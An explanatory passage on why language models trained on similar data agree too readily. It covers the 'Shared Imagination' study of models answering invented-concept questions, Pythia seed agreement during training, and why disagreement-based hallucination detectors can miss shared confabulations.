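Different companies train on much of the same web text, and Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data may disagree too little. *Shared Imagination* (2024) tested this directly on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. One model invented a concept and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, with four options, one of them marked as correct. Other models then picked the marked option 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the questions had no true answer.

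Shared training data are one possible reason, but the experiment can't isolate their effect. The options may also differ in ways that suggest which one the writer had in mind, as they often do in exams written by people. A model can use such a clue to make a reasonable prediction about the question, even without any information about the concept. An open question, such as when an invented strike began, has no options to compare.

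The Pythia runs give a more controlled example because they used the same data and differed only in seed. Agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when accuracy had only just begun to improve, and then fell to about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models at this stage rely mainly on how common each word is. That would explain the peak, since the models all learn the same word frequencies and have learned little else by then.

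Models trained on the same corpus can agree without evidence, but how often current models do so is unknown. They may agree without settling on a wrong answer. For example, if asked when the invented Dock Hill miners' strike took place, every member of an ensemble might assign the same probabilities to the same forty years, in which real strikes were common. The members would not disagree at all, so a detector that relied on disagreement would pass the question as safe. Each member's entropy would be high, about 3.7 nats if the forty years were equally likely, but it would be just as high for a fair draw from forty numbered balls, so entropy alone could not distinguish the two cases.
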